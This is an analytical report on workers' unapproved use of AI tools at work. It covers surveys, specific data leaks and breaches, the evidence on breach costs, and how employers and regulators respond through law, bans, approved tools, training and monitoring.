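*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work and found workers hiding their AI use from managers while discussing it freely with peers. Most of the interviews were with people in ordinary jobs, and the rest were with scientists and creative professionals. One software developer said that the developers shared their tools with each other and completely hid them from management. The developer had finished a task in 16 minutes that the employer expected to take a day, and kept the rest of the day as time off, which would have been a reason to hide even an approved tool.

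Workers were much more careful to keep their own voice and be able to stand behind their work than to show how much effort it took. On voice and responsibility, Van Nuenen and colleagues counted 464 cases in which people let AI obscure the truth and 344 in which they resisted. On effort, attention and uncertainty, the counts were 822 and 50. The cases of obscuring the truth include people who simply let AI fill a gap in their knowledge, so they don't measure deliberate deception alone. The participants came from crowdworking websites, an AI system interviewed each of them for 10 to 15 minutes, and a language model did most of the classification, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the difference between them.

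Sometimes clients want the use of AI hidden. A technical writer's clients in the same collection all wanted AI used, as long as detection software couldn't identify the text as AI-written.

Workers who don't mention using AI aren't always hiding it. In interviews for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 freelancers (39%) said they would disclose AI use only if a client asked, while three (7%) would not disclose it at all. Because AI was so common, they often felt it was unnecessary or awkward to raise the subject themselves. Some of the 31% of AI users in Deloitte's UK survey whose employers didn't know may also never have been asked.

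Hiding AI use also harms the workplace. People interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) removed signs of AI from their work to avoid judgement, which made it harder for colleagues to learn what the tools were good for. One data analyst had assumed that only junior staff used AI and was surprised to find that his boss did too. If everyone hides their use, staff may go on believing that their managers disapprove long after the managers have started using AI themselves.

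### Careless workers or unmet needs

Companies and journalists tend to attribute unapproved use either to workers' carelessness about the risks or to employers' failure to give them what they need. In *Shadow AI is actually the symptom*, Hale (2026) blames employers' failures in policy, tools and training.

Only 32% of respondents to Microsoft's poll were concerned about the privacy of company or customer data in consumer AI tools, and 29% about the security of their organisation's IT systems. These figures seem to support the charge of carelessness, but low concern may be reasonable if the text is harmless. The most common use was drafting and answering workplace messages (49%), and many of those would do little damage if they leaked. Low concern is harder to excuse among the 22% who used consumer tools for finance-related tasks.

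Ignorance of the risks is a weaker explanation. ITPro reports that 38% of IT professionals in the Ivanti poll used unauthorised tools, and they should know the dangers better than most. Most Dutch employees in KnowBe4's survey also knew the risks. People can still be careless about risks they know.

Unmet need explains the 28% in Microsoft's poll with no approved option and the blind and low-vision professionals working under a ban. It is a less convincing explanation for workers who have an approved tool. In Deloitte's Trust ID series, 37% of workers with generative AI available at work still used unapproved tools. Their approved tools may have been poor, or they may have preferred a familiar one. The 41% in Microsoft's poll who cited familiarity could fit either explanation, since people may stay with a familiar tool because the approved one is worse or because they never tried it.

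Asking workers only for their reasons is unlikely to settle whether they need unapproved tools, because "the company's tool isn't good enough" is a more comfortable answer than "I didn't think about it". An employer could learn more by asking staff to describe the last task they used an unapproved tool for, and checking how often the approved tool could have done it.

A randomised trial would be better still. An employer could give some departments a better approved tool, others a briefing on the risks, and a third group neither. If workers use unapproved tools because they have unmet needs, that use should fall mostly in the departments that get the better tool. If they do so out of carelessness, it should fall mostly in those that get the briefing. Besides checking its usage records, the employer would have to ask workers anonymously about AI use on phones and home computers.

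The trial should also vary whether managers can read the chats in the new tool. If workers kept using personal accounts only where managers could read the chats, the reason would be that access, rather than carelessness or a poor tool. The employer could then do more by changing who sees the chats than by buying a better chatbot.

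## Leaks and breaches involving AI tools at work

In March 2025 a temporary employee of the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet of flood victims' details to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, and held names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information. It did not include bank details, or passport, driving licence or tax file numbers. The breach affected 2,031 people in a programme that helps owners of flood-prone homes. The agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* contains a fairly full account of the case.

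OpenAI received the file, and anyone with the employee's login could have opened it. The NSW Reconstruction Authority said in its first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, that it could not rule out that the information had become public. It has since found no evidence that anyone posted the data online or that a third party accessed it. Searches of the internet and the dark web can find a copy offered for sale, but they can't show what happened to the file on OpenAI's systems. The agency doesn't specify the type of account. If it was a personal one on the default settings, OpenAI could have used the contents for training before the people in the spreadsheet learned of the breach.

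The agency disclosed the upload about seven months later, on a public holiday in October, and estimated that up to 3,000 people were affected, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. Outside forensic analysts later confirmed a lower number. The agency doesn't explain how it discovered the upload.

The known harm is the distress to the people affected and the cost of the response. The agency considers the risk of misuse low, but it still had to pay for the forensic work, write to everyone in the programme, arrange identity support and commission an independent review. The reviewers found weaknesses in governance, training and data security. Afterwards the agency blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its core systems, including the one for grants. The download limits have little to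 do with AI, since an employee who can export thousands of rows of health and address data could also have emailed them to the wrong person.

### A chatbot used by special permission

Workers can also trigger a security review by using a tool they have permission to use. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends federal networks against hackers.

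DHS had blocked ChatGPT for its employees when Gottumukkala joined in May 2025. Soon after, he asked the staff of CISA's chief information officer for special access, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. They presumably granted it, since he later used ChatGPT, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the exception covered contracting documents.

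The uploads triggered security alerts and a DHS review of whether federal information had been improperly exposed, according to four officials cited in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. The public learned of the uploads months later from Politico. US senator Grassley (2026) then wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February, citing reports that he had gone over the uploaded material with senior DHS officials.

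The alerts are evidence that documents went to OpenAI, but not that anyone outside the government read them. In chatbot leaks, the employer can sometimes establish what was sent, but it often has to rely on the AI company to find out what happened next.

### An AI tool with standing access

The 2026 breach at Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and web applications, involved a connected AI product rather than text pasted into a chatbot. An employee had connected the product, made by another company, Context.ai, to a work Google account. This kind of connection usually gives the product a token, a digital key that lets it into the account without the password until the key expires or someone cancels it.

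Attackers stole such a token from Context.ai and used it to enter the Vercel employee's account in March. From there they reached Vercel's internal systems and began going through settings that customers had stored for their applications. A timeline of the breach by the security company Trend Micro marks these steps as confirmed, mostly based on statements by Vercel and Context.ai. It marks as unverified an allegation that someone linked to the ShinyHunters hacking group offered Vercel's data for sale.

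Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. According to VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*, the attackers exposed "non-sensitive" settings, and Vercel found no evidence that they had accessed protected settings or tampered with the software packages it publishes. The "non-sensitive" label is somewhat misleading, since it seems to describe how Vercel stored a setting rather than how much damage a thief could do with it, and VPNCentral's headline calls some of the exposed settings secrets.

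One Vercel customer wrote on X that OpenAI had warned them about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before the announcement. This may have been an earlier sign of the breach, although Trend Micro notes that the account rests on a single source. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports that Vercel later suggested the compromise of Context.ai's product could affect hundreds of users at many organisations.

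It is unclear whether Vercel had approved the product, so the case is little evidence of whether unapproved tools are more dangerous. It better illustrates the difference between giving a tool standing access and pasting data into it. The New South Wales employee exposed one spreadsheet, and analysts could eventually count the people in it. A product with access to a mailbox or shared drive can reach whatever its permissions cover, including files created after the worker clicks "allow". Those files can be exposed even if the worker does nothing careless after that. The data is only as safe as the AI company's defences, and a thief who breaks into that company may get into many customers' accounts at once.

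These three cases can't establish how often such leaks and breaches happen. They became public because an agency notified the people affected, officials spoke to a reporter, and a hosting company had to warn its customers. When someone at a private company pastes a salary list into a personal chatbot, often nobody would notice, let alone disclose it.

### What workers admit to sharing

Surveys of workers cover some of those unnoticed cases. According to Journal of Accountancy, three-quarters of the employees in the Cybernews survey who used unapproved AI tools admitted to sharing possibly sensitive information with them, most commonly employee data, customer data and internal documents. Since 59% of all the employees used unapproved tools, about 44% of the whole sample admitted to this (0.75 × 0.59).

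This is more than four times KnowBe4's figure of one in ten UK employees, but KnowBe4's figure is for people who *knowingly* share *sensitive* information, while Cybernews asked about information that was *possibly* sensitive. A respondent who had pasted an internal document into an AI tool could reasonably say yes to Cybernews whether the document was a canteen rota or a redundancy plan.

PagerDuty's survey covers a third category of behaviour, workers sharing sensitive business and customer information with "public AI" (Hale, 2026, *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*). Employers may have approved some of the public chatbots involved, so this behaviour only partly overlaps with what Cybernews measured.

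A yes in any of these surveys could also stand for one sentence or 12,000 rows. This makes the results look more alarming than logs of individual conversations, even when the two are consistent. LayerX's logs, for example, contained sensitive data in only 6.5% of AI conversations. If each conversation had that same chance, *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a person with *n* conversations had shared something sensitive at least once would be

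1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 6.5% of conversations contain sensitive data and each conversation is independent, someone with 12 conversations, the median in LayerX's data, has about a 55% chance of having shared some at least once (1 − 0.935^12). For someone with 36, the average, the chance is about 91%. The true shares are probably lower because real conversations aren't independent: a payroll clerk routinely handles personal data, while a copywriter may never see any. Still, most AI users could have shared something sensitive even though few of their conversations contain it.

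None of these surveys shows how many of the workers caused harm. The most widely quoted evidence on harm is a study of what breaches cost.

### IBM's $670,000

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* estimates that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a breach. IBM, which sells security software and consulting, sponsored and analysed the study, and the Ponemon Institute, a research company, did the fieldwork independently.

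Ponemon's researchers held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. They asked people who knew about the breach to estimate its costs in four categories: finding and investigating it, notifying people, helping victims and paying fines, and losing business. The interviewees marked a position on a number line instead of giving a figure from the accounts. Ponemon left out very small and very large breaches, so the study covers only those with 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records. The New South Wales case would have been too small to include, judging by the number of people affected.

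IBM found that breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with a low level or none, a difference of $670,000.

IBM gives two other figures that are easy to confuse with this one. In an analysis of 30 factors, each taken separately, shadow AI was associated with a breach cost about $200,000 above the global average. Breaches that involved a shadow AI incident averaged $4.63 million, $190,000 more than the $4.44 million average for all breaches.

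The $670,000 is larger partly because it compares two opposite groups, while the other figures compare one group with an average that includes it. The groups also differ. If the "high" and "low or none" groups together make up the whole sample, the share in the high group must be

(4.44 − 4.07) ÷ (4.74 − 4.07) ≈ 55%.

Only 20% of the organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI. Most of those in the high group therefore had a lot of unapproved AI but no known incident involving it, and their breaches may have begun with a phishing email or a stolen laptop. IBM blurs this distinction in its key findings. Directly after a sentence about breaches due to shadow AI, it writes that "those breaches added USD 670,000" for organisations with high levels of shadow AI.

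IBM says 20% of the breached organisations suffered a breach "due to" shadow AI incidents, but the question printed with the result was only whether the organisation had "experienced a security incident involving shadow AI". Of those incidents, 44% compromised data. On that basis, about 9% of the breached organisations had data compromised through shadow AI (0.20 × 0.44).

### Why the extra cost is not an effect of shadow AI

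Measuring the effect of shadow AI on the cost of a breach would require comparing organisations that were otherwise alike. IBM's groups may differ in many ways, and location alone could produce a gap of this size. American organisations made up 11% of the sample, and their breaches cost an average of $10.22 million, compared with about $3.73 million for the rest. Suppose shadow AI had no effect on cost, but American organisations made up 15% of the high group and 5% of the other. The high group's breaches would still cost about $650,000 more on average (0.10 × $6.49 million).

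IBM doesn't publish the groups by country, so this is only an illustration. Company size or industry could have a similar effect. IBM acknowledges that it left organisational characteristics out of the analysis and can't determine how much of the results they would explain.

The link could also arise because an expensive breach makes an organisation more likely to discover unapproved AI tools. It brings in investigators, who may spend months going through the organisation's systems, while a company with a small breach may never look. In the 2025 study, 11% of organisations weren't sure whether they had had a shadow AI incident.

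Ponemon chose the organisations in the study by judgement, not at random, so IBM warns that margins of error can't be applied. IBM also believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. Every organisation in the study had already suffered a breach, so the results can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

A breach probably still takes longer to investigate if nobody knows which tools staff were using, and IBM found that breaches involving shadow AI lasted six days longer than average (247 days against 241). But an employer that removed every unapproved tool should not expect its next breach to cost $670,000 less.

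### The 2026 edition

The following year's study covered breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. The average cost of a breach rose to $4.99 million, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The study also found that the share of organisations reporting a shadow AI incident rose to 43%, and that breaches involving one cost an average of $5.39 million, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, first published in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery.

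This is $400,000 above the average for all breaches, which makes it tempting to conclude that the penalty has fallen from $670,000. The two figures measure different things. A fairer comparison uses the same groups in both years, those that reported a shadow AI incident and those that didn't. IBM's averages imply the cost for the second group:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| All breaches | $4.44m | $4.99m |
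| Organisations reporting a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Breaches involving shadow AI | $4.63m | $5.39m |
| Other breaches (calculated) | $4.39m | $4.69m |
| Difference (calculated) | $0.24m | $0.70m |

By this measure the gap nearly tripled. But Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, and the second group includes those that weren't sure. More security managers may also have learned to look for shadow AI, or started using the term for incidents they used to describe differently. The increase from 20% to 43% probably reflects some real growth, since AI use at work grew quickly over the period, but the study can't separate that growth from the relabelling.

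The security company Kiteworks treats the association as causal, writing in *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* that shadow AI incidents more than doubled, "driving average costs from USD 4.63 million to USD 5.39 million". Both figures are averages for breaches involving shadow AI, so a larger number of such breaches would not by itself raise them.

Kiteworks also reports that 21% of the shadow AI incidents led to a fine, which it presents as a sign that shadow AI has become a regulatory problem. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* also puts the share at more than one in five. But in IBM's 2025 study, 32% of all breaches led to a fine. Unless that share fell sharply in 2026, shadow AI incidents were less likely than the average breach to result in a fine.

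Emerging Europe reports that 49% of the shadow AI incidents caused data loss or compromise and 42% disrupted operations. Multiplying the 49% by the 43% of breached organisations that had such incidents suggests that about a fifth of all breached organisations had data lost or compromised through an unapproved AI tool. The same calculation for the previous year gives 9%.

### When the company approved the tool

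The strongest evidence that approved AI tools are also a danger is BlackFog's survey of November 2026, although IBM's study and most of the surveys encourage the assumption that the danger lies in unapproved tools. BlackFog surveyed 400 IT security decision-makers, half in the UK and half in the US, all at companies with more than 500 employees. It announced the main result in *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools* (McCague, 2026). *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 77% of the organisations with such an incident said an approved tool was involved.

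Of the 400 surveyed, 188 (47%) had seen sensitive data exposed. About 145 of those 188 (77%) named an approved tool, which is 36% of everyone surveyed. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 5 points for the 47% and 6 points for the 77%, so an approved tool would almost certainly be involved in most of the affected companies.

The remaining 23% doesn't measure the share of companies where an unapproved tool was involved, because a company could have had several incidents, or one in which a worker moved the same file through two tools. That share could be anything from a small minority of the 188 companies to nearly all of them.

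It isn't surprising that approved tools appear so often. Approval typically brings a contract, limits on training AI with company data and some access to logs, but it doesn't stop a worker from uploading the wrong spreadsheet or an AI assistant from showing a salary file to a colleague who shouldn't see it. Workers may even be less careful with an approved tool because they assume someone has checked it, though BlackFog's published results don't test this.

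"Approved" may also be too broad a label, since some of the 77% could be cases in which a worker pasted customer data into the free version of an approved tool, outside the company's contract. In BlackFog's January survey of employees (2026), 34% used free versions of approved tools.

"Exposure" is also a broad term that includes confidential information reaching a system not cleared to hold it, even if no one misuses the information. The New South Wales upload would count, and so might a single customer's address that an employee typed into the company chatbot against the rules. The 47% of companies that had some kind of incident may therefore include some that suffered no damage.

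The figure could still be too low, because respondents who can't tell what data left through AI tools can't report that it was sensitive. Just under half (48%) could document what kinds of data staff had sent to AI tools, and 62% could identify the users or departments sending it. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too* (Coker, 2026) emphasises this lack of visibility, which extends to approved tools.

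AI agents make the problem harder. Mitchell reports that 56% of respondents said agents acting for employees were outside their organisation's existing controls, rising to 70% in technology and telecoms. An employer may therefore be unable to stop even an approved agent from sending a file.

Of the 400 companies surveyed, 98% had a policy on AI use. Only about 8 didn't, so at least 180 of the 188 companies with an incident had one. Having a policy isn't enough to prevent exposure, but too few companies lacked one for the survey to show whether policies reduce it. Some respondents (35%) had written rules on what staff must not enter into prompts but no technical means of enforcing them.

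BlackFog sells data security software, so it stands to gain from concern about both unapproved and approved AI tools. Its January survey drew attention to unapproved tools, and its chief executive, Darren Williams, now argues that security teams "cannot stop at deciding which AI tools employees are allowed to use". If approved tools also need monitoring, a company that has dealt with its shadow AI is still a potential customer. The argument is still reasonable, and the CISA case fits it.

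### Which kind of tool is riskier

Approved tools could account for most exposures simply because people use them most, so the 77% figure does not show that they are riskier than unapproved tools.

To compare the risks, one needs to know how much people use each kind. Suppose, for simplicity, that each exposure involves a single tool, that a share *s* of exposures involves approved tools, and that a share *v* of all AI use at work is on approved tools. The risk per use of an unapproved tool, relative to an approved one, is then

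(1 − *s*) ÷ *s* × *v* ÷ (1 − *v*).

With *s* at 77%, the answer depends entirely on *v*:

| Share of use on approved tools | Risk of an unapproved tool relative to an approved one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 times |
| 77% | The same |
| 90% | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 5.7 times |

BlackFog doesn't report how AI use in these companies was divided between approved and unapproved tools. Usage records from other security companies suggest a fairly even split between company and personal accounts, which would put the risk of unapproved tools at the low end of the table. But those records cover different employers, and the type of account doesn't show whether the employer approved the tool.

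The calculation also assumes that security teams are equally likely to notice exposures through approved and unapproved tools, which is almost certainly untrue. An employer can often retrieve chats from a company account, but an upload from a worker's own phone leaves the employer nothing to find. If teams were three times as likely to notice an exposure through an approved tool, the figures in the table would triple, and the two kinds of tool would be about equally risky if use were split evenly between them.

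Approved tools seem safer in IBM's results. In its 2025 study, 20% of breached organisations reported an incident with shadow AI and 13% with approved AI. In 2026 the figures were 43% and 21%, if incidents involving an organisation's AI models and applications are counted as approved AI, as IBM counted them the year before. Like BlackFog, IBM doesn't report how much the organisations used each kind. The two companies also counted different events. IBM's figure for approved AI covers security incidents such as compromised plug-ins and attempts to extract a model's training data, whereas BlackFog's covers any exposure of sensitive data, so an employee uploading the wrong file to the company chatbot fits BlackFog's description much better than IBM's.

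An employer that tracks only the share of incidents on approved tools could misread its progress. For example, a company might have 100 exposures a year, all through unapproved chatbots. If it buys a good approved tool and most staff move to it, the next year there might be 60 exposures through the approved tool and 18 through unapproved ones. Approved tools would then account for 77% of exposures, even though the total had fallen by 22% and most of the exposed data was in accounts the company could search and delete.

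A more useful measure would be the number of exposures per worker or per thousand conversations, counted separately for each kind of tool. Employers would also have to record what was exposed and who could read it, because a name in a company account shouldn't count the same as a health file in a stranger's inbox.

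## What employers and regulators do, and how well it works

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises employers to reduce unapproved AI use instead of trying to eliminate it. It gave this advice in "The hidden risks of shadow AI", a post of 7 September 2026 for security professionals and large organisations. Infosecurity Magazine quotes David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, as saying that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He wanted them to talk openly with staff about the tools staff would like, and to make clear what secure use involves.

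The NCSC's main concern about chatbots is loss of control over data. A consumer service may store what staff enter or use it to improve its product, which makes data breaches, loss of intellectual property and regulatory failures more likely. AI agents can also have security flaws, and an attacker who exploits one gains access to the same data, services and privileges as the agent.

In ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, the NCSC said it was "not recommending that individuals stop using AI", only that they think about which service they are using before they share data. It advised employers to find out what staff need so that they can offer secure alternatives. This advice is much milder than the article's headline, which describes the NCSC as calling for a crackdown.

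The NCSC cited the 71% from Microsoft's poll as evidence that the practice is widespread. That figure includes anyone who has ever used an unapproved consumer tool. Others have since made it sound stronger. The security company DigitalXRAID changed "have used" to "use". The consultant Heaton (2026) wrote in the page title of *Your policy is why they went around you* that 71% "go around the rules", though many of those people may have had no rules about AI tools.

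### Why the employer is responsible

If a retailer's worker pastes a customer list into a personal ChatGPT account, the retailer is still the controller of that data under both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU. The law firm LegalVision explains that the UK GDPR applies when staff enter names or contact details into a chatbot. The employer then needs a lawful basis for that use, must be open about it with the people concerned, and must keep the data secure, but it can hardly do any of this for a chat it doesn't know about.

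If the upload is a reportable breach, the controller usually has 72 hours from discovery to notify the regulator under Article 33 of the GDPR. It may also have to tell the people affected under Article 34. A retailer that learned of the breach on Monday morning would have until Thursday morning to work out whose details were uploaded and how serious the risk was. It could often start with the chat itself if the worker used a company account, but if the account was personal, it would have to rely on what the worker remembers or is willing to show.

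The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), had received several reports of breaches in which employees shared patients' or customers' data with chatbots, often against agreements with their employer. It was concerned that the AI company could gain unauthorised access to the data, which would be a breach even if nobody else saw it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Dutch guidance means that using a chatbot to process personal data against company policy could itself be a breach.

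On that reading, an employer's own rules affect how many breaches it has. A retailer that bans chatbots could have more breaches than one that lets staff paste personal data into them. But permission doesn't make the pasting lawful, because the employer still needs a lawful basis and adequate security.

A ban also doesn't shift responsibility to the worker. The EU's highest court has ruled that an employer can't avoid liability by blaming a negligent or disobedient employee, according to the law firm Potomac Law. British courts may consider such rulings but don't have to follow recent ones.

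Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, reasons in much the same way in an example about a company called CarCover. The company forbids staff to upload personal information to generative AI tools and has software to detect it, but an employee still gives ChatGPT a customer's financial hardship application, which includes details of the customer's health and family. The regulator treats this as a disclosure by the company without consent. ChatGPT's summary also downplays key parts of the application, which could lead to a wrong decision about the customer.

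Responsibility is less clear once the data reaches the AI company. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the question of who controls chatbot inputs contentious. The AI company is usually only a processor when employees use a company account, but it may be a controller in its own right when they use a personal one. That would probably make the AI company responsible as well, without releasing the employer.

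The EU's AI Act also requires employers to address their staff's knowledge of AI, but an amendment weakened this duty in July 2026. Article 4 originally required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the change partly by the burden on smaller companies. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, ten days before the date Inside Privacy gives for national authorities to start enforcing the duty.

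According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the duty applies to employers of any size, including those whose staff only use chatbots. Employers don't need a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. The regulator still recommends keeping records of training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a failure in the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

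Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers people who use AI systems on the organisation's behalf. A worker who secretly uses a personal chatbot is doing the employer's work but without its permission, so it is debatable whether the duty extends to that use. An employer that trained only staff with company accounts might comply with the law while missing most of those who use unapproved tools. The Act matters to British employers mainly if they operate in the EU.

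### Banning the tools

Employer bans on chatbots have become rare, at least in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2024 across 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, teachers and software developers. About 6% of employers prohibited chatbots, 21% allowed them and 43% encouraged them. Bans persisted in some jobs that involve sensitive data or require high accuracy, such as financial advice and legal work.

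Employers' bans and limits seem to reduce the use of AI tools. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024) draws on a survey of 18,000 Danish workers. They thought ChatGPT could make them much more productive, but employers' restrictions often hindered them from using it. The survey doesn't show that restrictions end use.

The best-known evidence on losing access to a chatbot comes from Italy, where the data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and OpenAI blocked users for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days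 and then recovered. They also found more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, based on Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

People still cite the 50% figure, but Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that version of their study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which has a different result. It covers the daily output of over 36,000 GitHub users. After Italy's ChatGPT ban, less experienced programmers there briefly produced more and better code, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. Beginners may have benefited because they stopped losing time on poor suggestions from the ChatGPT of early 2023. The same ban would probably harm programmers' work more today, because AI tools have become far better at writing code.

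An employer's ban also differs from Italy's in who enforces it. OpenAI blocked the whole country, so people there needed special software to regain access. An employer can block ChatGPT on its own laptops and network, but a worker can get around that in seconds with a phone. The workarounds in Italy suggest that workers would also evade an employer's ban, perhaps more often than Italians evaded theirs.

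In a 2024 poll of workers by the business-software company Software AG, 46% said they would refuse to give up their AI tools if their employer banned the tools. Later sources cite the figure inconsistently. *Shadow AI: The hidden risk in AI adoption* (Durbin, 2025) gives it for "knowledge workers" without naming the poll, while the accounting body AAT credits Software AG but describes the refusers as a share of employees. The question was also hypothetical, and some of the 46% would presumably comply if a manager threatened them with a warning.

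Even a ban that many people ignore could reduce the total risk, provided that it doesn't make the remaining use much more dangerous. If a ban stops a share *r* of unapproved uses, and each remaining use becomes *k* times as risky because people move to devices the employer can't check, the total risk falls only if

(1 − *r*) × *k* < 1.

If 46% of users kept using the tools as much as before and the rest stopped, the ban would reduce the total risk as long as each remaining use was less than about 2.2 times as risky as before the ban (1 ÷ 0.46). But the people who refuse to stop are probably the heaviest users. If they accounted for 70% of all unapproved use, the limit would be about 1.4. An employer would find it hard to estimate how much riskier the remaining uses had become, because it could no longer observe them.

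A ban makes most sense where a single leak would be very serious and staff have little need for the tool. The one Australian organisation that credited blocking for its lack of shadow AI may just no longer be able to detect it.

### Supplying and encouraging approved tools

The Danish survey shows how much chatbot use varies with what employers do. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupation who were of similar age, gender and experience:

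| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the measures below | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily users made up 7% of workers where the employer did nothing, 18% where it only encouraged use, and 28% where it did all three.

These figures cover any chatbot use, approved or not, so they don't show that supplying a tool reduces unapproved use. The share of workers who had used a chatbot was 16 percentage points higher where employers provided only a company chatbot than where they did nothing. The other 41% may have moved to the company's chatbot, kept their personal accounts or used both. Finding out would require asking workers which accounts they used.

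Encouraging employees to use chatbots makes that use approved, but it doesn't by itself control where the data goes. Workers in the "encouraged use only" group had no company chatbot, so most of the 76% who used chatbots presumably used public ones, often through personal accounts. Their data could still go to an AI company under terms the employer hadn't agreed to. Of the 43% of employers that encouraged chatbots, 61% provided one, which leaves about 17% of all employers encouraging use without providing a tool (0.43 × 0.39).

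Humlum and Vestergaard call these comparisons descriptive. Enthusiastic workers may have already been using chatbots and then persuaded their employers to buy one. The pattern remained when the economists accounted for the employer's size, age and productivity, workers' tasks, and colleagues' reports of the employer's policy. But other factors, such as a manager's enthusiasm for technology, could still affect both the policy and the use.

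More direct evidence comes from Netskope, whose customers saw personal accounts become less common as company accounts spread. This is consistent with the idea that supplying approved tools reduces unapproved use, but Netskope had no comparison group of employers that supplied none. Deloitte also found in its Trust ID series that a good deal of unapproved use remains even when employers supply tools.

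Consultants make much bigger claims. Heaton writes that a business account on a mainstream AI service "removes most of the reason to go elsewhere", but gives no figures from companies that have tried it. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026) predicts that the organisations with the fewest incidents will be those that offer simple, approved access, not those with the strictest bans. Both companies sell advice, and neither claim is a measured result.

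An employer that approves ChatGPT without buying enough company accounts leaves some staff to use the free version. According to Milburn, about a third of BlackFog's respondents used free versions of approved tools.

Speed may matter as much as the number of licences. The NCSC's older guidance on shadow IT lists a slow or ineffective request process among the causes. The average number of tools awaiting a decision is

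new tools per month × months needed to assess each one.

If staff at a large company start using six new AI tools a month and each assessment takes three months, then at any time 18 tools will be in use while awaiting a decision. If the company cut the assessment to two weeks, it would reduce that number to three without banning or buying anything, though quicker assessments might be less thorough.

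### Training and clear rules

Training could reduce unapproved use by telling people which tools they may use, or make that use safer by teaching them what information not to enter. There is little evidence for either effect. In the Danish data, workers whose employers provided only training were more likely to have used a chatbot than those whose employers did nothing (69% against 41%). A course on the risks could therefore increase chatbot use, even if the employer expects it to discourage people.

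Humlum and Vestergaard also found that training without encouragement was associated with smaller reported benefits from chatbots. They suggest that some of these courses aim more to prevent misuse than to raise productivity, and trained workers were more likely to have new tasks in AI ethics and compliance. This is consistent with training making people more careful, but checking AI output for compliance is different from keeping customer data out of a personal account.

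The content of training probably matters more than whether it takes place. KnowBe4's surveys suggest that staff know the risks much better than they know their employer's rules, so a course on the rules could help more than one on the risks.

Heaton recommends a short list of what staff must never enter into any AI tool: customers' personal data, anything under a confidentiality agreement, passwords and other credentials, and unpublished financial figures. Unlike a list of approved products, this rule still applies when a worker finds a new chatbot that nobody has assessed. But Heaton's claim that four categories "beat four pages" is a consultant's judgement, and because the list also covers approved tools, it would forbid some reasonable uses, such as analysing customer data in a company account set up for that purpose.

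The amended AI Act is unlikely to produce much better evidence of whether training works. An employer can document its training with a list of courses and attendees, which wouldn't show whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. The Bundesnetzagentur does recommend regular evaluation. A useful evaluation would compare the use of personal accounts before and after a course. It would also include departments that hadn't yet taken the course, because the spread of company accounts could reduce the use of personal ones even without training.

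### Monitoring

An employer can't report, retrieve or learn from an upload it doesn't know about. A survey for SailPoint, which sells software for managing access to company systems, found that many UK businesses could not fully track how employees share sensitive information (Milburn, 2026, *The risks of unsupervised AI adoption in UK enterprises*). DigitalXRAID tells potential customers that they can start improving this tracking with tools they "almost certainly already have", such as data loss prevention software.

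Security software can detect some uploads, as it did in the CISA case. Showing that monitoring reduces leaks is harder. An employer that starts monitoring will usually find more incidents at first because it is looking for them. If the number later falls, staff may have become more careful or switched to using AI on their phones.

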